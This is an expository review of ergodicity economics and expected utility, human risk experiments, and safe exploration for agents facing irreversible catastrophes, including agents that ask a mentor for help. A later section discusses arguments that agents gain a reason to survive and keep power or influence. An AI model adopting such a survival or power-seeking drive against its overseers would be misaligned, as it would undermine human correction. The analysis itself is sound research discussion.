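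Peters illustrates the fourth step with choices that involve no risk. A job that pays $2,000 a month is better than one that pays $12,000 a year, although each payment is smaller. A savings account that pays 1% a month is better than one that pays 4% a year.

The right measure of growth depends on how wealth changes. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* shows that every invertible utility function matches some way wealth could change. The square root function matches wealth whose square root rises or falls by a fixed amount each round. If that amount is 1, a person with $100 moves to $121 or $81, and a person with $10,000 moves to $10,201 or $9,801. The richer person's swings are larger in dollars but smaller as a percentage.

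On this account, people who seem brave or timid may just face different circumstances. Suppose a player with $100 can keep tossing a coin that wins $50 or loses $40. Their wealth grows by $5 a round on average, so a growth maximiser plays. If the coin instead adds 50% to their current wealth or removes 40%, a growth maximiser refuses. But the case for playing the first game assumes that the player can go into debt. There is a 25% chance that the first two tosses both lose, which would leave $20, too little to cover another loss. An agent that can be ruined therefore can't rely on the average dollar gain per round any more safely than on expected wealth.

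### Expected utility without copies

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the second step. An expected utility is a score for comparing options, and nobody has to receive it. The theory's best-known justifications, by Ramsey, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, and by Savage, start from conditions on one person's preferences. For instance, someone who prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo should also prefer a 10% chance of Rome to a 10% chance of Oslo if the other 90% is the same either way. A person whose preferences meet a few conditions of this kind chooses as if maximising the probability-weighted average of some utility function. The proofs do not involve copies, repetition or long-run averages.

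The central reply to Peters is that the person can also assign values to whole histories. Suppose the owner of the drone with a 5% hazard values each completed flight at 1 and the crash at −10. "Always fly" yields an average of 19 completed flights before the crash, so its expected utility is 19 − 10 = 9. "Always wait" scores 0. If the owner values the crash at −30, flying scores −11 and the drone should stay on the ground. The owner can therefore rank the two policies by averaging over histories, which was not possible using the policies' time averages, and can assign any value to the crash.

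Doctor and colleagues add that Peters's method is the one that needs an ergodicity assumption. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* confirms that the translation between growth and utility works only for wealth dynamics in which some function of wealth changes ergodically.

The coin toss is therefore not a counterexample to expected utility. Farmer notes in *The Peters Paradox* that someone with logarithmic utility might hesitate to play a game that makes them reinvest everything in every round. In fact they would refuse the coin toss, as a growth maximiser would.

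### A thousand compounding bets

Both sides reject expected wealth as a goal but disagree about what should replace it. Suppose a player with $100 can bet on the same coin 1,000 times and must fix in advance the share of their wealth to stake each round. Staking 25% gives the fastest growth, but the share that maximises expected utility depends on the player's utility function.

| Utility of final wealth x | Best stake | Typical final wealth | Chance of finishing below $100 |
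|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | practically nothing | over 99.9% |
| √x | 50% | $100 | 49% |
| ln x (same as maximising growth) | 25% | $49,800 | 4% |
| −1/x | 12.5% | $10,600 | 0.4% |

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1971, and again with Robert Merton in 1974, that maximising long-run growth can't be the right aim for everyone. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, summarises the objection that maximising growth agrees with maximising expected utility only for a person with logarithmic utility. Merton and Samuelson thought other writers had wrongly hoped that the law of large numbers would make logarithmic utility right for everyone.

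A defender of growth can answer that the player who stakes 25% will almost surely overtake the others. This player has an 80% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 12.5% after 1,000 rounds, and a 99.7% chance after 10,000. But a person with the utility function −1/x still prefers to stake 12.5%, however many rounds there are, because they give more weight to rare bad runs. At a 25% stake, the expected value of 1/x stays the same, since (1/1.125 + 1/0.9)/2 = 1, so this person considers 1,000 rounds no better than keeping the $100. They value 1,000 rounds at a 12.5% stake as highly as a certain $2,200.

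Samuelson's objection succeeds if such a preference is reasonable, and it seems to be. Someone who could not recover from a loss may well give up most of their typical winnings to cut the chance of a loss from 4% to 0.4%. Expected utility theory also permits, but does not require, the choice in the first row of the table, where the player is almost certain to lose nearly everything. A designer who adopts the theory therefore still has to pick a utility function with care.

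### Few rounds, and money to live on

The long-run growth rate can be a poor guide when there are only a few rounds. Doctor and colleagues compare two processes that start with $10,000 and last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying wealth by 10 and a 0.01% chance of dividing it by 10^200,000, so it has about a 99.97% chance of leaving $10 million. Process A has the higher growth rate because B's rare loss is so extreme, but almost everyone would choose B.

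A person with logarithmic utility would also have to choose A, so the example counts against any rule that makes the logarithm compulsory. But the example depends on the short horizon. Over 100,000 rounds, process B would cause ten disasters on average, so the growth rates would summarize the outcomes fairly.

People also want to spend money while their wealth grows. Doctor and colleagues note that people try to avoid large temporary falls in income and spend more while they are raising children. Toda poses this as a challenge to growth theorists, in which an investor lives through youth, middle age and retirement and must decide how much to spend and invest in each period.

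Suppose this investor has $300 to spread over the three periods and earns 5% interest between them. If their utility is the sum of the logarithms of what they spend in each period, they should spend $100, then $105, then about $110. An investor who cared only about growing their wealth would spend nothing and reach retirement with about $331. To avoid recommending this, a growth theorist has to say what the wealth is for, which is the information a utility function contains.

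Toda calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience, on the grounds that it has so far produced few testable predictions. This seems too harsh, because Toda's own portfolio example contains one. If a stock fund returns 7% a year with a volatility of 20%, and a safe account pays 2%, a growth maximiser puts (0.07 − 0.02)/0.2² = 125% of their wealth into the fund, borrowing the extra 25%. An expected utility maximiser with a standard utility function divides this share by their risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. With a risk aversion of 3, the share is 42%. Nobody can observe risk aversion directly, so the growth theory makes the more exact prediction here and is easier to refute.

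### One gamble with a life

Suppose a patient has 5 years to live. A one-time operation would give them 30 years if it succeeds but kill them immediately if it fails. If the patient values life in proportion to its length, they should accept any risk of death below 83%, because at that risk the operation yields 5 years on average. If they value the square root of their years of life, the limit is 59%. A parent who mainly wants to see a child through school might value 5 years at 90 and 30 years at 100, and should then refuse any risk above 10%.

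A growth rate is little help to this patient because there are no repeated rounds to average over. As with the coin-tosser who might die in any round, using the logarithm either makes death infinitely bad, which rules out the operation however small the risk of death, or leaves that risk out.

Expected utility gives an answer here because the patient supplies the values, but the answer will be bad if those values are badly chosen. A reply to the forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* considers a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything a person has and a 49% chance of losing it. With square-root utility, the bet scores 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, against 1 for refusing, so the person declines. But they accept once the chance of winning exceeds 71%. If someone offers them ten such bets in a row at 75%, they take every one, with a 5.6% chance of having anything left.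 A designer therefore can't rely on ordinary risk aversion to make an agent avoid ruin.

### Where a utility function comes from

Peters's most durable objection to expected utility theory is that it barely constrains the utility function. An economist who sees someone refuse a bet can infer a risk-averse utility function and then cite that function to explain the refusal. Peters would instead observe how the person's wealth changes and derive the function from that. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) later set out the conditions a person's preferences must satisfy to count as growth-maximising. This gives Peters's approach the same kind of foundation as expected utility theory and makes it easier to see where the two differ.

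The derivation still assumes a preference. A constant function of wealth is also ergodic, but Peters excludes it by requiring the function to rise with wealth, which assumes that the person wants more wealth. Wanting the fastest possible growth is a further preference, and many people don't have it. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that psychology is fundamental to any general theory of such decisions. They see ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. In an online discussion, Ford adds that avoiding the paradoxes of expected value is not enough, and that the growth rule still needs an argument in its favour.

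Peters (2020) replied to Doctor and colleagues in *Nature Physics*, and eleven researchers, including Peters, replied to Ford and Kay in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). The eleven took Ford and Kay to mean that the growth model works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, so that it merely reproduces a version of expected utility. They answered that uncertainty is large where the model operates and that the two theories make different predictions in laboratory experiments. Ford and Kay had in fact argued that growth optimisation is never compatible with expected utility theory. They responded that the eleven had misread them and that their criticism stands.

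As the coin toss is repeated, a player's growth rate becomes more certain but their wealth becomes less certain. For a player who stakes 25%, the growth rate along one history has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points after 100 rounds and 0.11 after 10,000. One standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides wealth by about 3 after 100 rounds and by about 70,000 after 10,000. A person who cared only about the infinite long run would ignore these differences in wealth. They would not even mind whether they started with $1 or $1 million, since the long-run growth rate is the same.

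Peters also makes the more modest claim that growth maximisation is a null model, a simple starting point with the shortcomings of all such models. The criticism does not undermine this claim. If a designer knows only that an agent's wealth will compound over many rounds, logarithmic utility is a sensible default. Peters is also right that maximising expected wealth is unsafe for such an agent. Maximising the expected reward of each step is also unsafe when a step can be fatal. But none of this refutes expected utility theory, because the theory does not require utility to be wealth or single-step reward.

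### How people choose in experiments

Experimenters have tested whether people's risk aversion depends on whether gains and losses add to their wealth or multiply it. They usually measure risk aversion with a parameter η, where the utility of wealth x is x^(1−η)/(1−η), or log x when η is 1. Someone who maximises long-run growth should have an η of 0 when the changes are additive and 1 when they are multiplicative.

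Peters gives an example in which gains and losses multiply. One coin toss doubles wealth or cuts it by 70%, and another raises it by 30% or cuts it by 20%. A person with an η of 0 picks the first toss because it gains 15% on average, compared with 5% for the second. A person with an η of 1 picks the second because, with repeated play, their wealth would typically grow by 2% a round, whereas with the first it would shrink by 23%.

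*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 people in a brain scanner on two days. Each participant began the day with 1,000 kroner, about $155, and watched images that changed this sum. On one day each image added or removed a fixed amount, and on the other it multiplied wealth by a fixed factor. The participants then made 312 choices between gambles made up of these images. They did not see the results, and at the end of the day the researchers applied ten randomly chosen results to each person's money.

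On average, η rose by 1.001 between the additive and the multiplicative day (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17), almost exactly the predicted change of 1. Its most likely value was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The raw choices matched the prediction less closely. Linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in 25 of the choices each day. In those choices, participants picked the logarithmic option 72% of the time when gains multiplied, as predicted, but also 49% of the time when gains added, where a growth maximiser would favour the linear option.

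Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of this experiment. Participants received only a final payout, so an expected utility theorist should apply the utility function to that payout, not to each choice separately. The multiplicative session was also harder to work out, and people tend to be more cautious when they don't know the probabilities. The study's version of prospect theory, a popular psychological alternative to expected utility, also left out the tendency to misjudge probabilities. Someone who treats a 50% chance of the better result as if it were 45% will value a gamble between 90 and 10 at 46, and one between 60 and 40 at 49, so they will prefer the safer gamble even with linear utility.

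Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, showed 81 people the numbers for each bet and asked each person to make 80 choices. In 70 of these, the two bets had the same expected value but different risks. For example, a toss that multiplies wealth by 1.3 or 0.8 has the same average as one that multiplies it by 1.2 or 0.9. Long-run growth, however, is 2.0% a round with the first and 3.9% with the second. About half the participants saw a clock counting up but had no deadline. Those who saw the clock chose the safer bet more often than those who didn't when gains multiplied (P = 7 × 10⁻⁵), and equally often when gains added.

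Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that people who choose intuitively tend to favour long-run growth. But in each setting they compared people who had a time limit with people who didn't, so their results don't directly show that any one person becomes more cautious when gains multiply. They also gave cash prizes only to the six participants who finished with the most, which can reward risk-taking. People with more time to think may have noticed this incentive.

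The strongest evidence comes from Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. They published their design and planned analysis before collecting data, and analysed data from 58 people. Each participant made 160 choices in each of two sessions, one additive and one multiplicative, with 2.2 seconds per choice. Participants could see their wealth throughout, and each result changed it immediately. Payment was proportional to final wealth and averaged about $75.

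All 58 participants became more risk-averse under multiplicative dynamics. The group's risk aversion, η, was about 0.10 when gains were additive and 1.06 when they were multiplicative. People who were more cautious than others in one session still tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, so separate estimates might vary more.

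In the rival model, each person had one fixed utility function, with the same η in both sessions. Skjold and colleagues, who include Peters, call this a specific interpretation of expected utility theory. Their result is strong evidence against that interpretation, but a fixed utility function for the final payout could produce a similar shift in η.

Suppose a participant has logarithmic utility for the final payout, holds 1,000 points and confidently expects to earn another 4,000 in later rounds. If gains add, a coin toss that wins 500 or loses 400 will leave them with 5,500 or 4,600 at the end, compared with 5,000 if they decline. They accept, because √(5,500 × 4,600) is about 5,030. If gains multiply, a toss that adds 50% or removes 40% changes the final payout by the same percentages, whatever happens later, so they refuse. With the same utility function, the participant looks almost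 indifferent to risk in the additive session and cautious in the multiplicative one. Meder and colleagues consider it implausible that people could do the full calculation during such a task, but a participant can sense without calculating that later earnings will cushion a loss.

Even perfect evidence about how people choose would not settle how they should choose. If all 58 participants had ignored the change in dynamics, the logarithm would still have been the right function to use for the fastest growth, and Samuelson's objection would still have applied to anyone with a different goal. The participants also risked neither their own money nor their lives, so their choices are weak evidence of how people behave when a loss is permanent.

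## Exploring when the fatal actions are unknown

The delivery robot could compare its two routes because it knew that the crowd carried a 1% risk per trip and the detour carried none. A robot in a new city may have to find out which routes are dangerous, and the usual way to do that is to try them.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with its "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which from anything it has seen.

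Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One road leads to a town where it will make one delivery a day for the next 1,000 days, and the other leads to a ravine where it will be stuck and make none. The robot doesn't know which road is which. Let p be the probability that its program takes the left road. If the town is on the left, the robot makes (1 − p) × 1,000 fewer deliveries on average than a robot that knew the way. If the town is on the right, it makes p × 1,000 fewer. These two losses add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more, whatever p is. Waiting at the fork loses all 1,000 deliveries in both cases.

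A designer who is 90% sure that the town is on the left can still sensibly choose the left road, which yields 900 deliveries on average. But no program can guarantee a good result in both cases, because the robot learns where the town is only after it can no longer turn back.

### What the usual guarantees assume

Regret is the expected total reward of a reference policy, usually the best one, minus the agent's, when both start from the same state. Researchers usually try to prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that average regret per step falls towards zero. If regret equals √T points, it is 100 points after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.01 points a step to 0.001. At the fork, worst-case regret is at least T/2, so its average never falls below half a delivery a day.

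Most of these guarantees require that the agent can recover from its mistakes, so researchers either reset the agent regularly or assume a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A drone that can be repaired in a day after each crash can test every action many times and still lose only a small share of a long career. If the drone can't be repaired, the same testing is fatal. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that algorithms with a phase of random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter. If a program picks at random among four actions on 1% of its steps, and one of the four is fatal, it has a 0.25% chance of dying at each step and about an 8% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

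Recent research still relies on similar assumptions. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) allows states outside the communicating part of the environment, but only if the agent is sure to leave them for good under any policy. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes this as one of the most general settings that researchers have actively studied, and uses a choice between two absorbing states, much like the fork, to explain why so little work considers more general settings.

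Some guarantees drop the assumption by comparing the agent only with the best it can still do from its current position. A robot in the ravine gets no reward, but neither would any other policy from there, so its regret by this measure is zero on every later day. Its record looks almost perfect even though it has missed 1,000 deliveries. Plaut and colleagues instead run the reference policy separately, beginning at the original starting point, so every delivery the robot could have made in the town counts towards its regret.

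### Why trying everything ends in ruin

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current situation. This is a weaker guarantee than low regret, because earlier mistakes don't count against the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this guarantee is dangerous if the class is wide enough. The class in the paper contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones that change over time or never repeat a state.

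The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", which means that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is therefore either destroyed or incapacitated. For example, a drone permanently locked in a hangar can't crash, but it can do little else.

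The proof relies on an imaginary twin of the real world. Suppose storm clouds keep appearing, and a drone that flies into one has at least a 1% chance of being destroyed.

1. Imagine a world that is identical to the real one until the drone enters a storm for the 11th time, after which it receives the maximum reward forever.
2. A drone that has entered ten storms has a history that fits both worlds equally well.
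3. If it never entered another storm, it would miss the maximum reward forever in the imaginary world and break its guarantee there. It therefore has to enter an 11th.
4. The same argument applies to the 12th storm, the 13th and so on, so the drone must keep entering storms for as long as it survives.
5. Its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 storms and 0.004% after 1,000, and it falls to zero in the limit.

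The No Heaven condition matters in the third step because a drone that already received near-maximal reward would lose almost nothing by avoiding storms. Cohen and colleagues say that all the asymptotically optimal agents they know of would explore this much even without the condition. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. These agents may continue to face opportunities for destruction, but not on a steady share of steps.

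The theorem doesn't specify when the drone will be destroyed, which could be very late if it rarely enters storms. It also doesn't apply to an agent that is willing to give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9. It updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises expected reward. It can take a safe action that earns 0.5 a step, or a second action that earns nothing until some unknown time and 1 a step afterwards. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this time never comes.

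Trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 a step on average, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the chance that the action will ever give one drops to 1 in 103. Another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss out on higher rewards, but Cohen and colleagues consider its choice reasonable, and it seems clearly better than exploring until something kills it.

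### Safe actions and similar situations

A stronger guarantee requires information that the agent can't safely get by trial and error. The designer can supply some of it as a set of actions already known to be safe. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) combines such a set with a measure of similarity. The paper's example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers.

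The agent starts with a set of safe states and actions among which it can move freely. It also knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but not which ones lead to danger later, such as a step that makes a walker lose its balance a moment before it falls. For any two actions in any two states, the designer supplies a limit on how much their effects can differ. If the differences between their outcome probabilities add up to at most 0.02, the chance of a fall can differ by at most 1 percentage point. Before trying an action that might be dangerous, the agent practises a similar action it knows is safe until it can establish that the new one is safe too.

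Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent takes no dangerous action during training and does much worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. The guarantee covers the whole of training, so small risks on each step can't add up to a large one. However, the proof depends on the designer's similarity measure. If that measure treats a practice rope as similar to a rope between two towers, where the wind is much stronger, the agent could wrongly conclude that the high rope is safe.

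*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) instead assumes that the agent can always decline to act. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The paper also assumes that acting is worthwhile in the most familiar situation, and that its reward changes at no more than a fixed rate as situations become less familiar. The agent acts only within a trusted region and stops acting in any part of it where the evidence shows that acting does harm.

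The radius of the region is the natural logarithm of the planned number of steps, or about 14 for a million steps. If reward can fall by at most 1 point per unit of distance, the worst trial loses about 14 points, which is small compared with a possible total of a million. Regret then grows more slowly than time if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent that always acts in the first situation it meets, however strange, can have infinite expected regret. But caution isn't enough if every situation is very unfamiliar, since the agent has no safe way to learn whether acting would be good.

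A drone in mid-air can't abstain the way a parked one can. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model has no inescapable states. A drone that operates for a million steps can tolerate a loss of 14 points, but a crash eliminates all its remaining steps.

### Planning for the worst of several worlds

An agent can also be cautious by considering several models of the world at once. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

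Suppose a robot assigns 90% probability to a model where a shortcut is safe, 6% to one where it is fatal, and 4% to others. With β at 80%, the robot considers only the first model and takes the shortcut. With β at 95%, it must also consider the second, so it takes a detour.

This agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it can hand control to a mentor, such as a human operator. It does so with some probability when the mentor's way of acting might earn much more than the agent's own cautious plan, and always when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

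They also prove a safety result using another imaginary twin of the real world, in which all reward ends forever the first time some event happens. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish this twin from the real world. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering the twin and avoids the event, even if nobody has told the agent that the event is bad. As a result, it leaves unprecedented things to its mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead use a twin with endless reward to show that one kind of agent must try everything.

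The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without its mentor is at most (1 − β) divided by its initial belief in the twin. If that belief is 0.1%, reducing the limit to 1% requires a β of 99.999%. With a β of 95%, the formula gives 50, which has no effect as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter concede that the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

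A mentor can also help an agent that isn't pessimistic. Cohen, Catt and Hutter built an agent called Mentee, which lets its mentor act when it expects to learn a lot by watching. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave −30 points a step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor's behavior, but it can still enter a trap when acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

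### Asking only in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee that also counts the cost of earlier mistakes. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, never sees its rewards and can't be reset. It works as follows:

1. Predict what the mentor would do in the current state, using a set of candidate policies weighted by how well they have matched earlier answers.
2. Among the states where the agent asked because they were unfamiliar, find the nearest one in which the mentor chose the predicted action.
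3. If that state is further away than a threshold, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and remember the answer.
4. Otherwise, take the predicted action. On a small random share of steps, also ask the mentor, and use the answer to adjust the weights.

Suppose a drone must decide 10,000 times whether to fly or wait, and the only relevant feature is wind speed, from 0 to 100 km/h. With this range scaled to run from 0 to 1, the formulas give a threshold of 0.01, or 1 km/h, and the drone asks the mentor on a random 10% of decisions. The wind is now 31 km/h, and the drone predicts that the mentor would fly. If the drone once asked at 30.5 km/h because that wind speed was unfamiliar, and the mentor flew, the drone now flies. If the nearest such flight was at 28 km/h, it asks. A case where the mentor waited at 30.9 km/h doesn't count as a reason to fly.

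The proof needs an assumption called local generalisation. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a state at distance d from its current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L × d, where L is a fixed number. With L = 1, a wrong prediction at the drone's threshold adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk. The drone also makes few wrong predictions because it keeps learning the mentor's policy.

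With one feature, the total added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), where T is the planned number of steps. An irreversible mistake can lose the agent at most about T points, so regret grows roughly as T × T^(−1/4), or T^(3/4). The number of questions grows at the same rate. As a share of T, both fall from 10% at 10,000 steps to 1% at 100 million, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Local generalisation can fail if danger begins abruptly. If the drone's motors can cope with a wind of 40 km/h but not 40.1, the agent can't reliably infer from a flight at 40 how to act at 40.1. Adding a feature that records whether the wind exceeds the motors' limit would move the two states further apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the features themselves, but it needs an accurate measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to perfect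 detection of unfamiliar situations, which is still an unsolved problem.

### What the earlier results lacked

Kosoy had already proved that regret can grow more slowly than time in an environment with traps if the agent can ask an advisor. The agent chooses among a finite number of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It acts on its own only if every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor might take the same action. For example, if one plausible hypothesis implies that the advisor never crosses a certain bridge, the agent lets the advisor decide whether to cross.

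Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. In return, the agent's average reward approaches that of the best policy, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee only the mentor's level. Kosoy's agent also asks fewer questions. With a planning horizon of 10,000 steps, the main terms in the formulas are 1,000 points of regret and 10 questions for Kosoy's agent, and 1,000 of each for the drone that observes wind speed. But Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of states and hypotheses, and a real drone never meets exactly the same wind, load and traffic twice.

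*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many states, but its objective is only to avoid catastrophe. As the number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches that of a mentor it can ask for help, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. The objective gives no credit for deliveries, so a delivery drone could meet it by staying safely in its hangar.

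They left open whether an agent could also earn high reward, and the 2025 paper proves that it can. The proof uses the fact that the safety guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including ending up in states that the mentor would probably have avoided. An agent that avoids all such states stays close to the mentor's path and earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

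The 2024 paper also shows that similarity isn't enough if the mentor's policy is too complicated to learn. Suppose the range of wind speeds is divided into 10,000 narrow bands, and a coin toss has decided whether flying or waiting is right in each. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 bands, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. With L = 1, an average mistake carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of death, but together these mistakes reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 0.001%, while the mentor would be certain to survive. Both papers therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn.

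### The price of more features

In the 2025 paper, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features. This is always slower than T, but only slightly slower when n is large, because the mentor has to demonstrate actions throughout a space that grows exponentially with n. The table shows the main term for the number of questions, without constants or logarithms.

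| Features | Questions as a share of 1 million steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 4 | 25% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

A drone that must consider wind, rain, battery charge and load already has four features, and one that relies on camera images has far more. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions. A designer could also use fewer features, but leaving out one that matters would make dangerous states look familiar.

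The mentor's own safety record limits how safe these methods can make an agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that people may avoid a danger by sticking to what they know, even if they wouldn't recognise the danger when another agent approached it. This favours a mentor who demonstrates actions over one who only watches and intervenes. But even a careful human pilot has some risk of crashing on each flight, and a drone that crashes as often still meets the guarantee.

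## Why permanent loss can be a reason to keep options open

A robot that stops at a fork to ask which road leads to the ravine can still choose its route, which it couldn't do after falling in. Christov-Moore and colleagues generalise this kind of caution, arguing that an agent that can die should maximise its influence over its own future. Mortality does give most agents a reason to survive, but concluding that they should keep many options open requires a further premise about uncertainty.

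### From mortality to influence

The argument has six steps:

1. An embodied agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the world it acts in, so events in that world can damage them.
2. Wear and disorder push the agent towards terminal states unless it spends energy to stay out of them.
3. An agent with a drive to persist therefore has to keep itself in working order.
4. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so the agent has no influence over what happens next.
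5. Greater influence over future states therefore goes with greater integrity, on average.
6. Over a long life in an open-ended world, the agent should maximise this influence, which Christov-Moore and colleagues measure as empowerment, the information its actions can carry into its later observations.

The first two steps hold for any physical machine. A drone's battery drains and its rotors chip whatever its designer intended. The third step assumes a drive to persist, which living things have but a drone may lack. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a reason to survive that applies to almost any goal. A surviving agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can do better if some other action would serve its goal more. A drone with 100 deliveries left therefore has a reason to survive, but a drone whose owner will scrap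 it after tonight's delivery has that reason only until then.

The fourth step is true by definition, but the fifth does not follow from it. Suppose a drone can work from a valley base with 2 delivery addresses and a 0.1% chance of being wrecked on each flight, or from a mountain base with 20 addresses and a 5% chance. The mountain base gives it more choice about where to be tomorrow, but its chance of surviving 100 flights is 0.6% there and 90% in the valley. Christov-Moore and colleagues stress long horizons, over which a wrecked drone's lack of influence counts heavily. Even so, a drone with 20 addresses and an 80% chance of surviving can have more influence than one with 2 addresses and a 90% chance.

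Options protect an agent when they are different ways out of the same danger. If each landing site is closed 10% of the time, independently of the others, a drone in trouble has a 10% chance of finding nowhere to land with one site in range, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. Extra delivery addresses where it can't land safely don't improve its chance of survival.

Protection from death is also different from general control. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose without some information about their goals. The proof relies on a choice like this one. Suppose a drone will either crash or end up in one of three towns. One control system can rule out any one of these four outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely. Another can raise the probability of any one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at 1 in 6 each. If the drone only has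 to survive, it should use the first system, which makes survival certain rather than 83% likely. If it must reach a particular town, it should use the second, which gives it a 50% chance instead of 33%.

### What waiting is worth

Economists found a firmer link between permanent loss and keeping options open in the 1970s, when they studied whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974) showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay an irreversible decision.

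Suppose a parcel firm offers to buy a drone from its owner for 10, and the sale is final. Next month a survey company is equally likely to offer 16 or nothing, and the parcel firm's offer will still stand.

- Sell now: 10
- Wait: ½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13

Keeping the option open is therefore worth 3. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes this value as E[max] − max E. The first term, 13, is the average value of the best choice made after learning. The second is 10, the best average available without learning, because the survey company's offer averages only 8. The difference can't be negative, since an owner can always ignore what they learn. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the calculation uses plain averages.

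If the owner had to choose a buyer before the survey company decided, waiting would be worth 10, the same as selling now, so the option would be worth nothing. The OECD likewise says that in cost-benefit analysis, uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision rule only if there is also a chance to learn more.

Waiting has less of an advantage if the owner can undo the sale. If the parcel firm let the owner cancel for a fee of 2, the owner could sell now and cancel if the survey company offered 16. This plan is worth ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 12, only 1 less than waiting. With free cancellation, waiting would have no advantage.

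Waiting can also cost money, such as a month's storage and insurance. If it costs 2, waiting is worth 11 and the owner should wait. If it costs 4, waiting is worth 9 and the owner should sell. The choice reverses at a cost of 3. Bernanke (1980) reached the same rule for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluding that a firm should commit only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain.

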